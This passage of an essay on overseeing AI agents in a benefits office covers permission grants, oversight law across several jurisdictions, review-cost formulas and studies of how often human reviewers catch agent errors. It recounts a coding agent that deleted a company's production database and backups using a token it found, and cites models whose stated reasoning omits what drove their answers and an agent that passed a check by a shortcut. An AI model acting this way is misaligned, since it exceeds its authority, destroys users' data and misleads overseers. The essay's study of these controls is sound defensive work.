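For the benefits office, this means that permission to "process renewals" should never include the power to refuse one. If the office wants its agent to refuse claims, it has to write that power, and the grounds for using it, into the grant. Doing so guides the agent and makes somebody at the office think about the power before delegating it.

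A list requires the drafter to foresee every grave act, which is difficult because software can act in very strange ways. If the office instead forbade everything the grant doesn't mention, the agent would have no implied authority and would keep stopping to ask about trivial steps. A better compromise is to allow implied authority only for acts that are inexpensive and easy to undo, such as opening a record the agent has permission to read, and to require an express grant for everything else.

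### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

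PocketOS had asked the agent to do a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent had no permission to delete the data either. Implied authority might have covered investigating the mismatch, but no reasonable engineer would think it covered wiping stored data. The agent's rules, as it later quoted them, banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the data through a different service, so on a literal reading it didn't break that rule. A human would have realised that a ban on damaging the code also ruled out deleting the company's data.

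But its credentials allowed the deletion. The agent searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole account with Railway, which hosted the database. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

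PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and the next morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported.

Crane writes that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have stopped this deletion. Crane also wanted tokens restricted by operation, so that one made for managing domains could never delete data.

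Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Other organisations probably have similar gaps, because they designed their confirmation screens for people and let trusted programs bypass them.

Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the reasons a model gives may not be the real ones. Crane's more useful point is that instructions to a model are only advice, so other systems have to enforce the limits. A clearer rule might have prevented the deletion, but a narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have protected the data even if the agent had ignored the rule.

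### Making the permissions match the grant

Security engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu explain that this matters more for software than for people. People generally understand that being able to do something doesn't make it allowed, but software without explicit controls will act up to the limit of what it can do.

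The benefits agent needs read-only access to official records, and only for claimants with an open renewal. The payment system should accept the agent's instructions only for payments of existing awards to the bank account already on file. If the agent has no access to the system that sends refusal letters, it can't send one, however it interprets its goal.

These checks belong in the payment system or in the software around the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness. It turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action until a human approves it. The agent must not be able to edit the harness or find a password that gets around it.

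Tight permissions can interrupt an agent's work, because a language model chooses its approach as it goes and nobody can predict everything it will need. Staff who are tired of the interruptions may then give it a master password. Bucci and Lu want any expansion of authority to go through explicit review, so a request for more access should go to the named official rather than to any nearby colleague.

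One recommendation is that a system refuse any action it can't verify, even if the cause is only a network fault. That default suits deletions better than benefit payments, since blocking a payment may leave someone without food. If a check fails, a benefits office should pass the claim to an officer straight away. Access controls can't prevent harm from inaction, because an agent needs no permission to do nothing, so the office also needs a timer that moves late claims to a human.

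Money limits work best in pairs, such as one per claim and one per day. Suppose an agent makes 8,500 payments averaging £600 over 21 working days, or about £243,000 a day. The office sets limits of £1,200 per claim and £300,000 per day. If a fault doubles every payment, the per-claim limit still allows a typical payment, now £1,200, but the daily limit stops the agent after 250 of them. By then it has overpaid £150,000, much less than it would in a month of doubled payments. An officer has to be available to lift the daily limit when it stops correct payments on a busy day.

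Time limits should apply to each action as well as to the grant as a whole. If the agent starts a batch at six in the evening and the official revokes its authority at seven, a system that checked only at six would let the batch run all night. Bucci and Lu therefore recommend checking authority each time the agent acts. Some payments may already be going through when authority is revoked, so the office should decide beforehand whether to complete them.

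An agent may hand work to other agents only if its own grant of authority allows it. A sub-agent can never hold more authority than its parent, because the parent can't give away what it doesn't have. It should usually hold much less. For example, a sub-agent that reads payslips doesn't need the authority to make payments.

Sub-agents must share their parent's spending limit. Suppose the benefits agent starts five sub-agents and gives each a separate £300,000 daily limit. None has more authority than the parent, so comparing them with it one at a time would miss that together they could pay out £1.5 million a day. The sub-agents' authority must also end when the parent's does.

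### A one-page grant for the benefits agent

This sample grant assumes that the law allows software to make payments under fixed rules. It leaves every refusal and open question to an officer.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay people who still qualify under the benefit's fixed rules, in full and on time. |
| Permitted acts | Read renewal forms, and the official records of claimants with an open renewal. Ask a claimant for a missing document. Renew an award at its current rate, or at the new rate in the annual tables. Prepare files for officers, without recommending an outcome. |
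| Money limit | £1,200 per claim and £300,000 per day, including payments by any sub-agent. |
| Forbidden acts | Do not refuse, reduce, suspend or delay a payment. Do not decide whether a claimant had a good reason. Do not change bank details or official records. Do not use any password or token that the office did not issue for this task. Do not do anything with a similar effect by another method. |
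| Escalation triggers | Pass the claim to an officer the same day if records disagree, the claimant disputes a fact, the rules leave a choice, full payment looks wrong, a system denies access, or these terms do not clearly cover the next step. The case system will pass on any claim still unpaid after two working days. |
| Subdelegation | One sub-agent may read payslips. It has no access to payments and may not pass on its work. |
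| Expiry | This grant ends after three months. It ends sooner if the named official withdraws it, or if the model, its instructions or the benefit rules change. Open claims then go to an officer. |

The ban on similar effects is there because the written rule in the PocketOS case named the wrong tool. The early expiry is there because an agent may not respond to changed circumstances as a human delegate should. The restaurant manager should notice that the menu has changed, but the agent may keep applying last year's savings limit until somebody stops it.

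Other systems can enforce the money limits, the access restrictions, the two-day timer and the expiry. Most escalation triggers depend on the agent recognising a problem, such as a choice hidden in a rule that looks simple, so officers will have to check how well it does that.

The triggers also cost money. If the agent refers 850 of the 8,500 claims that should end in payment, officers will spend another 212.5 hours a month on them, at a cost of £6,800. With the £12,000 for refusals and reductions, the total is £18,800, still less than a quarter of the cost of reviewing everything. The office could reduce this total by finding out which trigger fires most often and clarifying the rule behind it.

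Before using the grant, the office should give two officers who didn't write it a list of 50 actions the agent might take, and have each separately mark which ones the grant allows. Wherever they disagree, the office should clarify the wording, because the agent can't resolve the ambiguity any better than they can.

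## How to match the kind of oversight to the authority

The one-page grant limits what the benefits agent may do, but the office still has to choose which decisions officers should check, and when. American constitutional law helps with part of this, because it ties the supervision officials need to the authority they hold.

### Officers with "significant authority"

The US Constitution's Appointments Clause recognises two kinds of federal officer. The President nominates principal officers, such as the heads of departments, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. Everyone else who works for the government is an employee, and the clause doesn't cover them.

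In Buckley v Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court distinguished officers from employees by their authority, holding that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. Lucia v SEC (2018) applied this test to the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. These judges run trials, decide what evidence to admit and can punish misconduct at a hearing. The Court held that they were officers even though the Commission can review their decisions. Authority can therefore be significant even when somebody else has the final say, which is a good reason to take an agent's authority seriously even if it only recommends refusals.

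Inferior officers also need a superior with real control over them. Edmond v United States (1997) concerned civilian judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court. They could overturn convictions and sentences. Justice Scalia accepted that this work was important, but the Court held that the judges were inferior officers because Senate-confirmed officials "directed and supervised" their work at some level. The department's top lawyer could take a judge off cases without giving a reason, and a higher court could reverse the judges' decisions, although it had little power to reconsider the facts.

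In United States v Arthrex (2021), a panel of patent judges had found a medical device company's patent claims invalid. The Director of the Patent Office could choose the panel and issue guidance, but nobody above the judges in the executive branch could reverse their decision. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this gave inferior officers too much power. The government argued that the Director could influence results by choosing the right panel. Chief Justice Roberts thought this made things worse, since nobody would then be openly responsible for the outcome. In dissent, Justice Thomas pointed out that the judges already answered to both the Director and the Secretary of Commerce.

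The lower court had tried to solve the problem by making the judges easier to dismiss. The Supreme Court instead let the Director review their decisions, and said the Director need not review every one. Arthrex then asked for a review, and the official standing in for the Director denied the request.

Kennedy v Braidwood (2025) concerned a panel of volunteer experts who recommend preventive health services. Most American insurers must cover the services it rates highly, at no charge to the patient. A Christian-owned business that objected to covering HIV prevention drugs argued that the experts were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the health secretary can dismiss the experts at will and can block a recommendation during the year or more before it binds insurers.

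### What the same control over an agent would require

The official who answers for the benefits agent may not have this control, even though she can overrule any refusal and switch the agent off. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

To reverse a decision, she first has to know that it is wrong, so she needs the payslips and records behind it as well as the agent's account of them. Zhu and Cai similarly call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check it with evidence from outside the model's own narrative.

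She also needs time. The health secretary has a year to block a recommendation, but an agent can send a refusal letter within seconds of deciding. If she wants to stop refusals before they do harm, the system has to hold them until she or one of her officers has looked at them.

An agent's errors also come in groups. If it has misread the payslips of 400 people with two jobs, she can't reasonably reopen the claims one by one while those people wait for money. She needs a way to find all the decisions that relied on the misreading and reverse them together. Google Cloud has proposed something similar, which groups an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together.

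The threat of removal can influence how a judge decides cases, but it doesn't deter software, so the power to remove an agent provides less control than it seems to. The remedy in Arthrex, a power to review decisions, therefore suits an agent better than the lower court's remedy of making removal easier.

If the official switches the agent off, someone else has to do its work. Deciding 10,000 claims a month takes 2,500 hours, or about 17 officers. If the office has moved those officers to other jobs, the official can't switch the agent off without leaving claims undecided. One simple fallback is to renew every award at its current rate for a month. Some people would get money they no longer qualify for, but nobody would go without food while the office found out what had gone wrong.

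The switch must also work even if the agent tries to interfere with it. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. The report recommends putting the controls outside the software's reasoning loop. It also describes responses short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the agent down or cutting off its access to one sensitive system. The benefits office, for example, could block the agent's payments while letting it continue to read forms.

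A superior who can reverse any decision can also reverse correct ones, and a manager who is short of money might pressure officers to overturn payments. The office should record who reversed each decision and why.

Appointments law determines who needs a superior and what powers the superior must have, but it hardly addresses how often the superior should use them. The Patent Office's Director could have satisfied the Court without reviewing any decisions. Several current schemes for AI are meant to be more specific.

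### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making scales oversight with the likely impact of a system's decisions. Before a federal department uses software to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one, it fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and permanent.

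At levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. Higher levels also require more staff training and more senior approval. A department's top official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

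The scheme is clear, and a busy department can apply it without philosophical expertise. One weakness is that it normally gives a whole system one level, so an agent that both pays and refuses claims could end up with too little oversight of its refusals or too much of its payments. The office could avoid this by assessing the two functions separately.

A department also gets 15% taken off its impact score if it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks. A system that scored 55% of the maximum would then drop from level III to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Good safeguards make a wrongful refusal less likely, but they don't reduce the harm to someone who loses a month's income because of one.

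### Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The company that provides such a system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The company must also help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much.

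For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve anything. But in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A benefits office would have no such rule and would have to decide for itself how often officers should intervene.

It has some time to do so. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the duties, originally due to apply from August 2026, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to benefits systems. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits systems designed to work largely without humans, and point out that an agent doesn't automatically count as high-risk. More broadly, they criticise the Act for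 assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is less true of an agent that adapts.

Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus's companion report was written with agents in mind. It assumes that nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions, so it calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The methods include prior approval, monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and an organisation can relax its approvals as an agent proves reliable.

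Singapore's framework for AI agents proposes human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond a boundary the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world effects, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

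Grading individual actions suits the benefits office better than Canada's approach of grading whole systems, because paying a claim and refusing one have very different consequences. But the Consensus isn't binding, and it leaves the thresholds to whoever deploys the agent. Two offices could both follow Principle 10 even if one checked every refusal and the other checked one in 50.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

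The FCA has chosen to give examples rather than set levels. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, describes good practice and areas for improvement that the regulator has seen in its work with firms. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, which firms had complained was hard in new situations.

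The FCA has no separate set of AI rules, so the nearest thing to a variable for setting oversight is foreseeable harm to customers, which its Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that the October guidance also treats dependence on suppliers as a risk. In November the FCA added that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

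In its September findings on AI and cyber resilience, the FCA mentions guardrails including human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on what a model may access (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Human approval is sensible, but firms still have to work out which actions are higher-risk.

So far, financial firms seem to have dealt with the problem mainly by giving agents little authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Eighty per cent had deployed some. Forty-six per cent had agents that could act within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents in the coming year for tasks such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes.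 Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

| Scheme | What the oversight depends on | What it would mean for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| US appointments law | Whether authority is significant | Somebody can reverse its decisions or remove it |
| Canada's directive | Likely impact of the system's decisions | An officer makes the final decision if the system reaches level III |
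| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Risk, autonomy and context of use | Officers can understand, override and stop it |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action | Officers approve refusals and review payments in batches |
| FCA's examples | Foreseeable harm to customers under existing rules | The office would have to justify its own choice |

The table applies each scheme as if it covered the office. All of them point towards more oversight for more serious decisions, and Principle 10 comes closest to a usable plan. But an office could follow any of them and still not know whether an officer would do more good by spending the next 15 minutes checking a refusal or a payment. That depends on how often each kind of decision is wrong and whether the officer would notice the error.

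### Mathews v Eldridge

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Mathews v Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back trouble. In 1972 officials decided, mostly from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing only after that. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing beforehand, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in Goldberg v Kelly (1970).

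The Court ruled against him, using three factors that American courts still apply. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would help. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court thought that disability decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports, so a hearing beforehand would add little. It also thought that people on disability benefits were generally less desperate than people on welfare, and that anyone who won a later hearing would get full back pay. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the whole family slept in one bed, hardships that back pay could not have undone.

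The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Of the people who took their cases to a hearing, 58.6% won. The Court preferred a figure of 3.3%, which was based on everyone who had been denied benefits and left out mistakes that officials corrected earlier. A benefits office should also base its error rate on all its decisions, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. But appeals miss the mistakes that nobody challenges, so the office can measure errors better by deciding a random sample of cases again.

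### A formula for choosing what to review

The three factors fit into a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and k the cost of the review. Prior approval is worthwhile when

p × L × c > k.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. L must include the claimant's loss as well as the office's, because the office, like a health insurer, usually saves money when it refuses a claim.

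Suppose 1% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong, with an average loss of £300, and 3% of its proposed refusals and reductions are wrong, with an average loss of £2,000. The second loss is larger because a refusal can lead to debt or missed rent. Officers catch 60% of mistakes of either kind.

| | Payments | Refusals and reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Loss prevented per review | £1.80 | £36 |
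| Cost per review | £8 | £8 |
| Loss prevented if officers review all | £15,300 | £54,000 |
| Cost of reviewing all | £68,000 | £12,000 |
| Hours needed | 2,125 | 375 |

Officers should therefore review every refusal before it takes effect, but not every payment. The grant already leaves refusals to officers, and based on these numbers, reviewing them seems worthwhile even if the law let the agent decide. Reviewing everything would cost £80,000 but prevent only £69,300 of losses.

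All these inputs are guesses, so the office should check how far off they would have to be to change the answer. Reviewing refusals would still be worthwhile if only 0.7% of them were wrong, or if officers caught only 14% of the mistakes. Reviewing payments would be worthwhile only if more than 4.4% of them were wrong. The decision to review refusals is therefore quite safe, even though catch rates can fall badly in practice. The office should also subtract from the benefit of review any harm officers do by overturning correct decisions.

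Retrospective review prevents only the part of the loss that the office can still undo. If r is that share, it is worthwhile when

p × L × c × r > k.

If half the harm from a wrongful refusal cannot be undone by the time an officer reads the file, reviewing the refusal afterwards is worth £18. This is still more than £8, but approval beforehand prevents twice as much loss for the same work. Waiting for approval does little damage if the office keeps paying the claimant until an officer decides.

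For payments, by contrast, a retrospective review is worth £1.62 if the office can put right 90% of the loss from a wrong payment, only 18p less than prior approval. To gain that 18p, the office would have to make thousands of people wait for money they are entitled to.

### Finding the payments worth checking

Even if only 1% of payments are wrong on average, some can be much more likely to be wrong than others. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest requiring human authorisation for high-risk or low-confidence actions and letting the rest proceed with less supervision. They illustrate this with an email agent but don't test it.

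Suppose the office can pick out the 500 most doubtful payments, and 8% of them are wrong. Reviewing each one is then worth £14.40, so these payments should require an officer's approval before the money goes out. The other 8,000 have an error rate of about 0.6%, so reviewing each one is worth about £1.

Finding those 500 is the difficult part. A model can report high confidence and still be wrong, so the office should first use closed claims to check whether the agent makes more mistakes when it reports less confidence. It could also have a second model decide each claim and send the disagreements to officers. At 10p a claim, this would cost £850 a month, which the extra reviews would easily cover if the 8% figure held up. But both models can misread the same payslip and reach the same wrong decision, particularly if they come from the same company.

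The formula treats every decision separately, which can be misleading with agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. No single sale lost enough to justify a manager's time, yet the business lost money over the month. When an improved version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

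The best reason to sample payments that aren't worth reviewing for their own sake is that the sample can reveal a shared cause of errors. Checking one in 20 of the remaining 8,000 would cost £3,200 a month and find one or two wrong payments, worth a few hundred pounds. But suppose 30 of the 45 wrong payments in this group share a cause, such as a misread payslip. If officers catch 60% of the errors they see, they have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the 30 in the first month, and an 84% chance within two. If they then find and fix the cause, instead of only correcting that one payment, the office prevents £9,000 of losses every month.

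Live monitoring can work similarly, with an officer watching totals instead of claims. Suppose a fault adds £60 to every payment. The office would overpay about £24,000 a day, too little to trigger the grant's £300,000 daily limit. If officers would otherwise take five working days to notice, catching the fault on the first day saves about £97,000. Even if this happened only once in two years, the saving would average £4,000 a month. An officer who checks the running totals for 15 minutes twice a day, and can stop the agent, costs £336 a month.

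The office would then use a different kind of oversight for each kind of authority. Officers would decide every refusal, approve the 500 doubtful payments, check a sample of the rest and monitor the totals. This would take around 610 hours a month and cost about £20,000, including the second model, a quarter of the cost of reviewing everything.

### Mashaw's objection

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, criticised the Mathews test in an article published the same year, *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge*. He argued that the test measures a procedure only by the accuracy it adds and the money it costs, and leaves out dignity and equality. Such calculations also tend to favour whatever is easy to count.

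The formula above has the same problem. Suppose an officer could phone people before refusing them, explain what was about to happen and listen to their answers. If the calls never changed a decision, they would add to k without raising c, so the formula would have the office cut them. Yet people may care a great deal about hearing the decision from a person, and it seems wrong to give that no value.

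A more serious problem is unequal treatment, because the formula can lead the office to neglect the people who are hardest to help. Suppose some claimants' documents are in a language that no officer reads. If 6% of the refusals in this group are wrong, twice the usual rate, but officers catch only 5% of those mistakes, a review is worth £6 and costs £8. The office would then stop reviewing this group's refusals while continuing to review everyone else's.

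One reply is that the office has drawn the wrong conclusion from its numbers. The catch rate is low because officers can't read the documents. If a translator added £10 to the cost of each review and raised the catch rate to 60%, the review would cost £18 and be worth £72. The office should use the formula to compare possible kinds of review, because if it tests only the existing kind, it will miss the better one. This doesn't fully answer Mashaw, since for some people no affordable review will work well, and they would still be entitled to the same consideration as everyone else.

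Defenders of the Mathews test can also reply that ignoring costs harms people. Reviewing every payment would cost £68,000 a month, which might otherwise pay for officers who answer the phone or help people fill in forms. Without those officers, claimants could spend two hours on hold, which doesn't treat them with much dignity either.

Another option is to give dignity a numerical value and add it to L. That would keep everything in one sum, but whoever chose the value could get almost any answer they liked, and few claimants would find out what value was used.

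It would be better to set some minimums first and use the formula only to allocate the officers' remaining time. For example, an officer could consider every refusal, with a translator where needed, and anyone refused could ask to speak to someone with the power to change the decision. Cost still matters when setting the minimums, so Mashaw's objection still partly applies, but this approach lets people argue about the choice. If 300 claimants a month asked for a 15-minute conversation, the office would pay £2,400, and a legislator could reasonably say this was too much or too little.

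## How to tell whether the human overseer has real control

Under the benefits office's plan, an officer considers every refusal, and the plan's calculations assume that officers catch 60% of the agent's mistakes. An officer who signed refusals without reading the files would still formally comply with the plan, and claimants would get the same letters. American courts spent eight years on a similar problem in a dispute about the cost of selling cattle.

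### "The one who decides must hear"

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order limiting what market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner had taken the evidence and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral arguments, but the agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of it and had only consulted his staff without the agencies present. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the US Supreme Court that the order would be invalid if these allegations were true, because "the one who decides must hear".

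Hearing, in this sense, includes reading. The parties could argue in writing, an examiner could collect the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the person deciding then considered it. This would let a busy official delegate much of the preparation to an AI agent, such as finding a claimant's payslips and putting them in order. But an officer who refused the claim just because the agent had sent her the file would not have heard the claim.

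The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, after the Secretary had testified that he dipped into the record to get its drift. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court threw out the order, mainly because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. So an official who reads the record carefully can still give an unfair hearing. For example, a benefits officer could study a savings figure for an hour without discovering that the money belongs to the claimant's mother.

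By 1941, *United States v. Morgan* had reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time. The trial judges had let the agencies' lawyers question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied, whom he had consulted and why he had disregarded a memo from one of his officials. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Nobody may question a judge that way, because it would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and he thought officials who make judge-like decisions deserve the same respect. Also, if everyone who lost a case could cross-examine the official who decided it, officials would have little time to decide cases.

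Under these rulings, the official has to consider the case, but the person who loses usually can't ask whether she did. Courts have since allowed such questions where there is strong evidence of bad faith, which a claimant will rarely have. This mattered less when human staff prepared the files, because an official who had to talk to them would probably learn something about the case. An agent can give officers 1,500 finished refusals a month, each with tidy reasons, and the officers can sign them all without learning anything about the cases.

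*Morgan* interpreted a statute that required a full hearing, so it doesn't cover every form an office processes. But the office still has a good reason to follow the rule, because claimants can't find out whether anyone read their files and the office can check using its own records and tests.

### Whose reasons are in the letter?

Even when American courts won't examine how an official made a decision, they can reject the official's stated reason if it wasn't the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding it seemed "contrived".

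In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that agencies that let a language model write regulations must still give real reasons for them. They were responding to a plan from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan gave a person 12 minutes to review each proposal the AI generated, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice in this way gives up its duty to deliberate and risks having a court find its reasons contrived. They would also require the agency to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable.

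The argument about deliberation seems right, but it would be hard to prove in court. The 12-minute figure is public only because the *Washington Post* obtained the plan. The demand that the agency explain its method is easier to enforce, because a court can check whether the agency wrote an explanation. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and don't say how much human involvement is enough. No single number of minutes could settle that, because 12 minutes is far too short for a federal regulation but might be enough for a simple benefit renewal.

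If the agent drafts the refusal letter, the reasons in it may not be the officer's or the ones that actually led to the agent's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. People also invent reasons for their choices, but an officer who reads a model's explanation still can't assume that it describes what produced the answer.

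As an easy precaution, the officer can write the reason for a refusal herself before she sees any draft, in a sentence or two that cites the document she relied on. This doesn't prove that she thought carefully, but it does mean the reason comes from a person who can explain it and can be wrong about it.

### What overseers miss

Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, ran the largest recent test. Its Claude Code asks users for permission before running many commands, and they approve 97% of these requests. Like the benefits officers' 98% agreement rate, this rate doesn't measure how often people approve something harmful. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers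 caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures when it replaced most of the requests with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Users may look harder at plans because plans arrive less often and describe in plain words what will happen. Or they may just have more opinions about plans.

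Errors that look like good work are harder to catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents didn't.

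Participants seemed to become more attentive for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the task immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when there was one trouble-free task in between. These samples are very small, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Nobody had asked for seven of these actions, which included reading bank transactions and buying an airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action separately still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, they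 allowed 32%.

Another group set rules beforehand for types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked them about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so an office will learn very little about whether its officers have real control by asking them whether they feel in control.

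None of these people were benefits officers with 15 minutes per file, so the office shouldn't adopt any of these catch rates. But it also shouldn't trust its 60% figure until it has measured its own catch rate.

### When a review costs more than it saves

The formula for choosing what to review multiplies the chance that a decision is wrong by the loss and by the catch rate. If officers catch only 10% of wrongful refusals, a review is worth

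0.03 × £2,000 × 0.1 = £6,

and it still costs £8. Over a month the office would spend £12,000 on reviews that prevent £9,000 of losses. Of the 45 people whom the agent would wrongly refuse, officers would rescue four or five instead of 27. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, a review would be worth £8.16 and barely cover its cost.

The calculation shows that this kind of review is bad value, not that the agent should send refusals by itself. Without any review, the 45 mistakes would still happen and nobody would catch even the four or five. If officers took 30 minutes and again caught 60%, each review would cost £16 and be worth £36. If no affordable review works, the office should stop using the agent to pick out claims for refusal.

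A poor review also does harm that the formula leaves out. A claimant who sees an officer's name on the letter may assume that someone checked the decision and decide not to appeal.

### Right answer, wrong method

A catch rate counts wrong outcomes, so it misses cases where an agent reaches an acceptable answer by a faulty method. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

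A benefits agent could reach the right decision for the wrong reason by applying last year's savings limit to a claimant whose savings are above both years' limits. The refusal would be correct, and an officer who checked only the outcome would approve it. But the next claimant might have savings between the two limits, and the same error would then produce a wrong decision.

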